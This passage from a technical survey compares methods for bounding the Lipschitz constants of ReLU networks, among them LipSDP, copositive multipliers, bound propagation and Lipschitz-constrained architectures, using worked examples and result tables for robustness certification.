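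The proof is correct when T is diagonal, and later work uses that form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) adopts it explicitly to avoid the counterexamples. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the version with all the multipliers gave values almost equal to a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. These values are not guaranteed to be upper bounds, so their closeness to the lower bound is not evidence that LipSDP is tight.

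### How far LipSDP can exceed the interval maximum

The diagonal version is itself a relaxation, so its bound can be larger than the interval maximum. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022), the paper behind the tool GeoLIP, studies the size of this gap. For a network with one hidden layer (two layers of weights) and a single output, LipSDP's bound is at most √(π/2) (about 1.253) times the interval maximum.

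The argument writes each slope as uᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is 1 or −1. The squared length of the gradient is then a nonnegative quadratic in the signs. A semidefinite relaxation replaces the constant 1 and each sign by a unit vector, and each product by an inner product. Its maximum equals LipSDP's smallest ρ. A random hyperplane through the origin turns the vectors back into signs, with 1 for those on one side and −1 for those on the other. By a theorem of Nesterov, these signs achieve on average at least 2/π of the relaxed value. The square of the interval maximum is therefore at least 2ρ/π.

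Three neurons are enough to produce a gap. Let

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ᵀx) + ReLU(a₂ᵀx) + ReLU(a₃ᵀx),

where the aᵢ are unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other. Any one of them has length 1, any two add up to a vector of length 1, and all three add up to 0. The interval maximum is 1, which is also the true constant. LipSDP gives √(9/8), or about 1.06, and the product of the layers' norms gives 2.12. With many neurons spread evenly over all directions in the plane, the ratio of LipSDP's bound to the interval maximum approaches 1.11. It approaches 1.253 as the number of dimensions grows as well, so no smaller factor holds for all networks.

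The factor does not limit how far LipSDP's bound can be from the true constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) + ⋯ alternates between slopes 1 and 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. With 100 neurons, the interval maximum is 50, and LipSDP's bound can't be lower than that. For the convex networks in the hardness proofs, however, the interval relaxation is exact, so LipSDP approximates the true constant to within about 25%, even though computing it exactly is NP-hard.

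For ℓ∞ perturbations, Grothendieck's inequality replaces Nesterov's theorem. It implies that, under the same conditions on the network, Shor's relaxation of the interval problem gives a bound less than 1.783 times the interval maximum.

### Every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies

Slope restriction is only one of the quadratic inequalities that hold for ReLU. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, describe all of them. For a layer of n ReLUs, an incremental quadratic constraint is a symmetric matrix M with 2n rows such that

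(Δz, Δy)ᵀM(Δz, Δy) ≥ 0

for every pair of pre-activation vectors.

We can test whether M is valid by fixing which neurons are on at each of the two inputs. Every pre-activation is then a known sign times its absolute value, and every output is either that absolute value or 0, so the expression is quadratic in the 2n absolute values. A matrix is called copositive if its quadratic expression is never negative when the variables are nonnegative. M is therefore valid exactly when the matrix for each of the 4ⁿ pairs of on/off patterns is copositive.

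Testing copositivity is itself hard. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the standard substitute of requiring each matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, and the converse also holds for matrices with at most four rows.

They tested the constraints on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs.

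| Constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope restriction (LipSDP with diagonal T) | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| The same plus a new constraint on pairs of neurons | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
| Lower bound from 10 million random pairs of inputs | 1.1817 | – |

The new constraint is (Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)² + 2ΔyᵢΔyⱼ ≥ 0. It validly couples two neurons, unlike the one in LipSDP, but it doesn't help here. The complete set of constraints closes the gap to four decimal places.

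All of the excess in the 1.2528 bound comes from LipSDP's relaxation of the interval problem, so this improvement does not come from a better model of the slopes. The printed weights allow only eight on/off patterns, and the largest gradient norm among them is 1.1817, so the interval maximum already equals the sampled value.

The same limit applies to every network, because these matrix inequalities leave out the biases, so any bound they give must hold for all possible biases. For any on/off pattern and any input, we can set the biases layer by layer so that the pattern occurs at that input, and the network then has that pattern's gradient there. So even the complete set of incremental constraints can't produce a valid bound below the interval maximum. It can only bring a loose semidefinite bound closer to that maximum, using computation that grows as 4ⁿ.

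### Constraints that hold only on a region

To get below the global interval maximum, a method must use information about where the inputs lie. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, do this with Local-LipSDP, an extension of LipSDP. They first propagate linear upper and lower bounds through the network to find a range for each pre-activation over the region. A neuron that is always on over the region then satisfies Δy = Δz, and one that is always off satisfies Δy = 0. Unstable neurons keep the slope restriction to [0, 1]. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the range of the derivative over the pre-activation interval replaces [0, 1].

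This is the semidefinite form of the interval relaxation with pre-activation ranges. Kuang and colleagues note that propagated ranges become uninformative when the region is large.

Fixing the stable neurons can still help a lot. Hashemi and colleagues trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, using a method that encourages robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. For one image, they searched for the largest radius at which the local bound computed for that radius certified the label.

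| Bound | Lipschitz bound (ℓ₂) | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.3764 | 0.0277 |
| Local | 6.7529 | 0.0589 |

The certified radius more than doubles without any exact slope constraints on the unstable neurons. Both radii include division by 28 to convert from the Euclidean norm.

On a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Local-LipSDP also gave tighter bounds than FastLip and LipLP (LipMIP with fractional slopes). A good relaxation of the cruder model can therefore give tighter bounds than a weak relaxation of the exact one, as with LipOpt-4 and HR-1. However, LipLP works with ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, so the comparison requires a conversion that may account for part of the difference.

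### Copositive multipliers

Ebihara and colleagues use properties of ReLU beyond its slope. They fix one input x̄ and bound how far the output can move from its value at x̄, over all inputs x within Euclidean distance ε of x̄. Because only x varies, the constraints can describe the ReLU's values at x instead of changes between two inputs, and the biases stay in the problem.

For networks with one hidden layer, the method starts from the exact description of the ReLU graph given earlier: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The numbers 1, yᵢ and yᵢ − zᵢ are nonnegative, and so is every product of two of them. A copositive matrix Q gives the most general inequality of this kind, because its quadratic form is nonnegative whenever its inputs are. Copositivity is hard to test, so Ebihara and colleagues restrict Q to matrices with nonnegative entries, which gives a semidefinite program.

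These multipliers provably include several older families, including the pairwise coupling that was invalid in LipSDP. The coupling is valid here because it compares two neurons at the same input.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that ReLU and its flipped version, −ReLU(−z), satisfy the same purely quadratic constraints, because reversing all the signs leaves every product unchanged. Including the constant 1 makes y itself one of the products, and requiring y to be nonnegative excludes the flipped version.

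### A test that proves the bound exact

The dual of Ebihara and colleagues' program maximises over a moment matrix H of the constant 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs. As in Shor's relaxation, the constraints need to hold only on average, so the maximum can be too high.

If, however, the optimal H has rank one, it has the form vvᵀ with v = (1, x*, y*), and the averages come from a single point, at which every constraint holds exactly. The vector x* then lies within ε of x̄, y* contains the true ReLU outputs at x*, and the output change there equals the upper bound, so the bound is exact and x* attains it. Ebihara and colleagues point out that the older multipliers do not support this conclusion, because the corresponding dual constraints allow y* to differ from the ReLU output.

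The bound is exact if the solution has rank one, but it can also be exact when the rank is higher. If two different inputs both attain the maximum, a solver may return a mixture of them, which has a higher rank.

Sometimes the bound really is loose. Take the two-neuron function again, with x̄ = 0 and ε = 2.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest output change from x̄ | 1 |
| ε times the true local Lipschitz constant | 2 |
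| Bound from Ebihara and colleagues' program | 2 |
| ε times LipSDP's bound | 4 |

The program improves on LipSDP because it requires the average of y₁y₂ to be nonnegative, but it still returns twice the true change. Its solution mixes four points, two of which give a ReLU an output of −2. The program allows this because its constraints apply only to averages over the points. No optimal H has rank one in this case, so the test correctly fails to confirm that the bound is exact.

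### Numerical results

Ebihara and colleagues first tested a random network with three inputs, six ReLUs and three outputs. At ε = 0.1, the program bounded the output change by 0.1088 in 0.05 seconds. H had rank one, and the input recovered from it changed the output by the same amount to the four decimal places given.

They then turned to SDP-NN, the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons that Chen and colleagues also used. The multiplier matrix for the whole network would have 1,001 rows, which they call numerically intractable, so they first removed the stable neurons, whose pre-activations cannot change sign within the ball. In a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x̄, a neuron's pre-activation differs from its value at x̄ by at most ε times the Euclidean norm of its weight vector. If that is too little to change the sign, the neuron is either always off and can be deleted, or always on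 and can be merged into a linear term. The smaller network has exactly the same outputs throughout the ball.

For an image of a 2 and ε = 0.1, only 26 unstable neurons remained. The program took 2,289 seconds (about 38 minutes) and returned a bound of 0.1416. H again had rank one, and the worst-case image attained the bound. With the factor of √2 for the Euclidean norm, any score difference can change by at most 0.2003. This is less than the margin of 0.2101 between the two highest scores, so the image is certified at this radius.

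The radius makes this problem much easier than the one Chen and colleagues solved with HR-2. Their ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains images at a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8, where far more neurons can switch. Two successful tests, one on a toy network, also don't show how often the optimal H has rank one.

### What "local" measures here

Ebihara and colleagues define the local Lipschitz constant as the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x̄)‖ over the ball, with x̄ fixed. This measures the change in output without dividing by the distance between the inputs, and it differs from the largest gradient norm in two ways. Both differences can be seen in functions of one variable with x̄ = 0 and ε = 1.

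| Function | Largest change divided by ε | Largest ratio with x̄ fixed | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The steep part of ReLU(x − 0.9) lies far from x̄, so no ratio measured from x̄ reflects its slope. The other function is steep at x̄ but soon levels off, so dividing by the full radius gives a value smaller than its slope at x̄.

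Dividing 0.1416 by 0.1 gives 1.416, which is only a lower bound on the network's largest gradient norm over the ball. Neither number is comparable with the Lipschitz bounds of LipSDP or HR-2, and the rank test did not prove a gradient bound exact.

This definition helps when certifying one image, because εL can overestimate how far the scores move from their values at that image. In the two-neuron example, the exact Lipschitz constant allows a change of 2, but the largest possible change is 1. However, a bound on the change is valid only for the centre it was computed for.

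The rank test also applies to gradients. If Shor's relaxation of the exact gradient problem has an optimal matrix of rank one, the slopes and input in that matrix satisfy all the exact constraints, so the relaxed value equals the exact maximum.

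## Faster bounds for larger networks

LipMIP's published tests stop at 120 hidden neurons, and HR-2 needed hours for a single layer of 500, but image classifiers can have tens of thousands of hidden neurons. Methods for networks of that size drop the exact link between the slopes and the shared input x, but recover part of it from the range of each pre-activation.

### Fixing the slopes of stable neurons

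The basic method computes a range for every pre-activation, fixes the slopes of the stable neurons and lets the other slopes vary over [0, 1]. LipBaB and Local-LipSDP also use this method.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) shows when this is enough. Its slope is u₁ + u₂.

| Region | Range of x − 1 | Range of −x − 1 | Bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | −1.5 to −0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
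| [1.2, 1.8] | 0.2 to 0.8 | −2.8 to −2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| [0, 3] | −1 to 2 | −4 to −1 | 1 | 1 |
| [−2, 2] | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two regions no neuron is unstable, so one gradient evaluation gives the exact Lipschitz constant. This holds for any depth.

The bound is also exact on [0, 3], where only the first neuron is unstable. A single unstable neuron has slope 0 at some inputs in the region and slope 1 at others, so allowing any slope in [0, 1] doesn't increase the largest gradient. The bound can be inexact only when at least two neurons are unstable, as on [−2, 2], where no input turns both on.

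The radius determines how many neurons are unstable. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weight vector a moves by at most ε‖a‖₁ from its value at the centre. If that value is 0.8 and ‖a‖₁ = 16, the neuron is stable for every radius below 0.05. If no pre-activation is zero at the centre, every neuron in the network is stable below some radius, and the bound is exact there. That radius may be very small, because the neuron closest to switching determines it.

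### Tighter ranges make more neurons stable

For deeper layers, the result depends on how we compute the ranges. For example, a second-layer neuron might have pre-activation z = y₁ − y₂ − 1.5, where y₁ = ReLU(x + 2) and y₂ = ReLU(0.5x + 1) are first-layer outputs. Both first-layer neurons are on for x between −0.5 and 0.5.

Box propagation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. Combining their ranges, 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.75 to 1.25, gives a range of −1.25 to 0.25 for z, so the second-layer neuron appears unstable. Substituting the formulas for y₁ and y₂ instead gives z = 0.5x − 0.5, which lies between −0.75 and −0.25, so the neuron is always off. If the network's output is ReLU(z), the bound on the output's slope falls from 0.5 to the correct value, 0.

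Linear bound propagation makes this kind of substitution throughout a network, replacing the output of each unstable neuron with two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below it. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least κz for any fixed κ between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer leaves a linear function of the input, whose largest value over a ball is easy to compute.

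### Bound propagation on the Clarke Jacobian

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply the same technique to the gradient. They extend the network's computation with a backward graph, which starts from the output weights, builds the gradient backwards as LipMIP does, and ends by computing its norm. The forward pass supplies the pre-activation ranges, which limit the slopes each ReLU can take in the backward graph.

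Bound propagation then runs through the backward graph from the norm towards the output weights. These weights are known constants, so substituting them gives a numerical upper bound. Two operations along the way are nonlinear and need a relaxation.

One is the absolute value in the norm. If a gradient entry g lies between −1 and 1.5, then |g| is at most 0.2g + 1.2, the line that meets |g| at both endpoints.

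The other is the product of a backpropagated number w with a neuron's slope u. If the neuron is stable, the product is 0 or w. If it is unstable, uw lies between 0 and w. When w can have either sign, say from α < 0 to β > 0, the tightest straight lines around the product are

α(β − w)/(β − α) ≤ uw ≤ β(w − α)/(β − α).

Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid line is tighter at any point between α and β. For w between −1.5 and 1.5, the lines are (w − 1.5)/2 and (w + 1.5)/2, which are 1.5 apart.

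RecurJac, an earlier algorithm that improved on FastLip, is a special case. It uses the constants α and β, which are 3 apart in this example, as the limits on uw, so the limits do not vary with w. Suppose two first-layer neurons receive the same w, one always on with input weight 1 and the other unstable with input weight −1. The gradient is w − uw, whose largest possible value is 1.5. The sloped lines bound the gradient by w − (w − 1.5)/2, which is at most 1.5 and therefore exact. The constant limits bound it by w + 1.5, which can reach 3.

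The optimality proof covers one product at a time, for a given range of w, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller bound for the whole network. On one small two-layer network, RecurJac returned a bound of 15.45 and the new method returned 16.00, while the exact constant was 15.42.

### Optional branching

If time permits, Shi and colleagues tighten the bound using branch and bound on the slopes of unstable neurons. They branch next on the neuron with the highest score, which estimates how much the neuron's relaxation contributes to the bound.

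Unlike LipBaB, the method as described doesn't check whether any input satisfies a subproblem's conditions, and when it splits a neuron, it leaves the other neurons' ranges unchanged. For the two-neuron function on [−2, 2], it would split both neurons, keep the impossible case in which both are on, and still return 2. Complete branching therefore gives the maximum of the interval relaxation with pre-activation ranges rather than the exact constant.

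### Effect of the radius, and comparison with LipMIP

The table gives results for a network with 16 inputs, 64 neurons in each hidden layer and ten outputs, over ℓ∞ balls of four radii. Times are in brackets. LipMIP had a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and an asterisk marks the upper bound it had reached when time ran out.

| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
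| LipMIP | 15.49 (8 s) | 15.71 (404 s) | 102.64* | 244.47* |
| LipBaB | 15.49 (3 s) | 17.13 (60 s) | 30.59 (63 s) | 56.03 (60 s) |
| RecurJac | 15.49 (19 s) | 16.17 (18 s) | 20.25 (17 s) | 65.28 (18 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, no branching | 15.49 (4 s) | 16.00 (5 s) | 17.45 (6 s) | 40.34 (6 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, branching | 15.49 (5 s) | 15.82 (14 s) | 16.30 (14 s) | 32.70 (60 s) |
| Product of the layers' norms | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

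At radius 0.01, all the local methods return the exact constant, as expected when every neuron is stable. At radius 0.05, branching comes within 0.7% of LipMIP's exact value in about a thirtieth of the time. The branching search ended well before its 60-second limit, which suggests that nothing was left to split. If so, 15.82 is the maximum of the interval relaxation, and the exact slope constraints could lower it only to 15.71.

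The exact constant at radius 0.1 is unknown, but it can't be smaller than 15.71, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The bound of 16.30 is therefore at most 3.8% too high. For this network, up to radius 0.1, knowing which neurons are stable gives a bound nearly as tight as exact constraints could give.

At radius 0.2, however, all the local bounds computed without branching are worse than the product of the layers' norms, which ignores the region. A large ball makes many neurons unstable, and the error of each relaxation feeds into the next. Both kinds of bound are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the smaller.

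Depth has a similar effect. For an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the bound was 35.64 without branching and 30.32 with it, compared with 195.16 for RecurJac and 180.87 for the product. LipMIP's upper bound after 1,000 seconds was 18,938.

### Image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also computed bounds for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, averaging over the first 100 test images of each dataset. The small MNIST network has fully connected hidden layers of 20 neurons. The others are convolutional, applying the same small filters at every position of the image. Based on their stated dimensions, the MNIST convolutional network has about 9,000 ReLUs and the larger CIFAR-10 network about 94,000.

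| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues, no branching | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutional layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
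| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutional layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the authors computed the RecurJac column with their own implementation of RecurJac's relaxation, because the original program couldn't handle networks of this size.

LipMIP ran out of time even on the fully connected MNIST network. Its upper bound after 120 seconds was 14,219, over four times the product bound. The digit networks that Jordan and Dimakis had solved with LipMIP also had hidden layers of 20 neurons, but they distinguished only two classes. LipMIP returned no bound on the convolutional MNIST network.

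Branching lowered the bound for the fully connected network from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds. A minute of branching lowered the convolutional network's bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. With thousands of neurons to choose from, branching can cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations in a minute. Training each MNIST network from five random starting points gave similar averages.

These results show that the method runs on networks of this size, but not that its certificates are useful. Each value K bounds all the scores together, so the margin test needs a margin above 2Kε. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation of one brightness level (ε = 1/255), the smaller CIFAR-10 network would need a margin of 146 and the larger one 8,231, far beyond what an ordinary classifier is likely to have. The paper reports no certified accuracy, and it gives no radius for these image tests, so it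 is hard to judge how local the bounds are. According to the paper, networks with tens of convolutional layers remain difficult, and the approach may be much looser for the Euclidean norm.

Ranges for the individual gradient entries can also show that the output increases with a particular input throughout a region, which is true if the lower limit of that input's entry is positive there. On a network that predicts income level, this method proved that the predicted chance of a high income rises with age for 40 of 100 people, while RecurJac proved it for 32.

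### Refining slope ranges layer by layer

For the Euclidean norm, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines pre-activation ranges with the quadratic constraints of LipSDP. Each neuron has its own slope range [α, β], which gives the constraint

(Δy − αΔz)(βΔz − Δy) ≥ 0

on the changes in its pre-activation and output between two inputs. With α = 0 and β = 1, this is LipSDP's constraint. A narrower range can only lower the optimal bound.

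LipSDP handles all the layers in one large matrix. This method splits the matrix condition into an equivalent sequence of smaller conditions, one per layer. After each layer it keeps a positive definite matrix M for which

ΔyᵀMΔy ≤ ‖Δx‖²

holds for any two inputs in the ball, where Δy is the change in that layer's outputs. The next layer then takes four steps:

1. For a neuron with incoming weights w, √(wᵀM⁻¹w) is a Lipschitz bound on its pre-activation.
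2. Multiplying this by the ball's radius limits how far the pre-activation can move from its value at the centre.
3. The resulting range fixes the slope if the neuron is stable.
4. A small optimisation problem, which involves only two consecutive weight matrices, sets the multipliers for the layer and gives the next M.

In the network ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), on the ball of radius 0.5 around 0, the first neuron is unstable, but its output changes by no more than x does. The second pre-activation is −1 at the centre and moves by at most 0.5, so the second neuron is off throughout the ball. The method returns the correct constant, 0, while LipSDP's global bound is 1.

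If all the neurons in a layer are stable, the method merges that layer exactly with the next one. When the whole network is stable, only one matrix remains, and its norm is the exact Lipschitz constant.

The method has three variants. The most accurate, Acc, uses one multiplier per neuron and solves a small SDP at every layer. Fast uses a single multiplier per layer. CF replaces the SDP with a formula, but this requires widening the slope range of an always-on neuron from [1, 1] to [0, 1]. CF therefore benefits from always-off neurons, but it benefits from always-on neurons only when the whole layer is stable.

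All three methods choose the multipliers one layer at a time. With the same slope ranges, their bounds can't be tighter than the bound from an SDP that chooses all the multipliers together, so they can't fall below the interval maximum either.

### Measured tightness and speed

The experiments in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* use random networks with up to 70 layers and 120 neurons per layer. Running time grew linearly with depth, and CF was almost instantaneous. For networks of 30 or more layers, the original LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit, so the comparison used a version that splits the network into ten-layer pieces and multiplies their bounds. On one network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, Acc's bound was over 10⁷ times smaller than the bound from this split version of LipSDP.

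This factor depends on more than the accuracy of the small SDPs. It also depends on how flat the network's output is in the chosen region, which is almost flat in a way a global bound can't reflect, and on the error added by multiplying the pieces.

A separate test varied the radius of the region from 5 down to 1/3,125 for a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLUs, which have slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The product of the layers' norms is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, and the gradient norm at the centre of the region is only 0.0015. As the radius shrank, the bounds from all three variants improved by many orders of magnitude. Acc's bound dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both then approached the gradient norm at the centre.

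That gradient norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the bounds are nearly exact for very small balls. The merging step guarantees this when every neuron is stable in the ball. It is unclear how much the method overestimates the constant at larger radii, because the paper has no exact values for comparison and doesn't test the method against bound propagation or LipMIP.

The paper reports results on MNIST for an ELU network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients. For 20 images, Fast's local bounds certified Euclidean radii that were on average 6.14 times larger than those from the product bound.

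### Designing networks for a simple bound

Kuang and colleagues, two of whom also developed ECLipsE-Gen-Local, argue instead for building and training the network so that the product of its layers' norms is already a tight bound. This bound requires no optimisation after training and holds for all inputs.

Part of the product bound's error comes from how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the layers' norms. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, researchers searched for the scaling that minimises the product.

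| Method | Euclidean bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rescaling the neurons | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE, the earlier global version | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieves 54% of the SDP method's improvement in about a ninth of the time.

Their new design replaces the ReLU with an activation that takes a number v and passes on both cos v and sin v. The squares of their derivatives, −sin v and cos v, always add up to 1, so a small change in v changes the pair by an equal distance at every input, whereas a ReLU that is off blocks the change. The activation layer therefore has Lipschitz constant 1, and the bound is again the product of the matrix norms. Trainable scales inside the activation can adjust the relative size of the units without affecting the bound.

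Training adds the product bound to the loss as a penalty and increases the penalty's weight whenever the bound exceeds a target. This can tighten the bound without changing what the network computes. For example, the matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1) multiply to the identity, but the product of their norms is 10. Replacing both with identity matrices leaves the function unchanged and lowers the bound to 1.

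Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. They compared the new design with four ReLU architectures that satisfy the target by construction, and with an ordinary ReLU network trained under the same penalty. The new design had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest targets, and an architecture called CPL had the lowest at the other three. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the new design was about as accurate as the alternatives. The experiments include no unconstrained network, so they don't measure how much the Lipschitz limit itself hurts performance.

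The differences in loss seem to have only a small effect on the certified radius. At a target of 100, the new design's loss was 8.4 × 10⁻⁹, 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, an architecture built to satisfy LipSDP's condition. An image with exactly this loss has a margin of at least 18.6, which certifies a Euclidean radius of 18.6/(100√2), or about 0.131. The same calculation gives 0.125 for Sandwich. At a target of 10, it gives 0.53 for the new design and 0.57 for CPL. These are rough figures from average training losses, but they suggest that the target affects the certified radius far more than the architecture does.

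Despite its reputation, the ordinary ReLU network also had a lower loss than all four special ReLU architectures at the three loosest targets. At those targets, penalising the product bound during training was enough, without a new activation function or an SDP.

The design helped more clearly with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1 in a norm learned during training, the design's autoencoder had a reconstruction error on the training images 12–24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks barely improved on principal component analysis or did worse.

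This approach can't certify an existing network without retraining it, and the evidence so far comes only from MNIST. Its bound is also Euclidean, and converting it for ℓ∞ perturbations of a 784-pixel image multiplies it by 28, so a target of 10 becomes a bound of 280.
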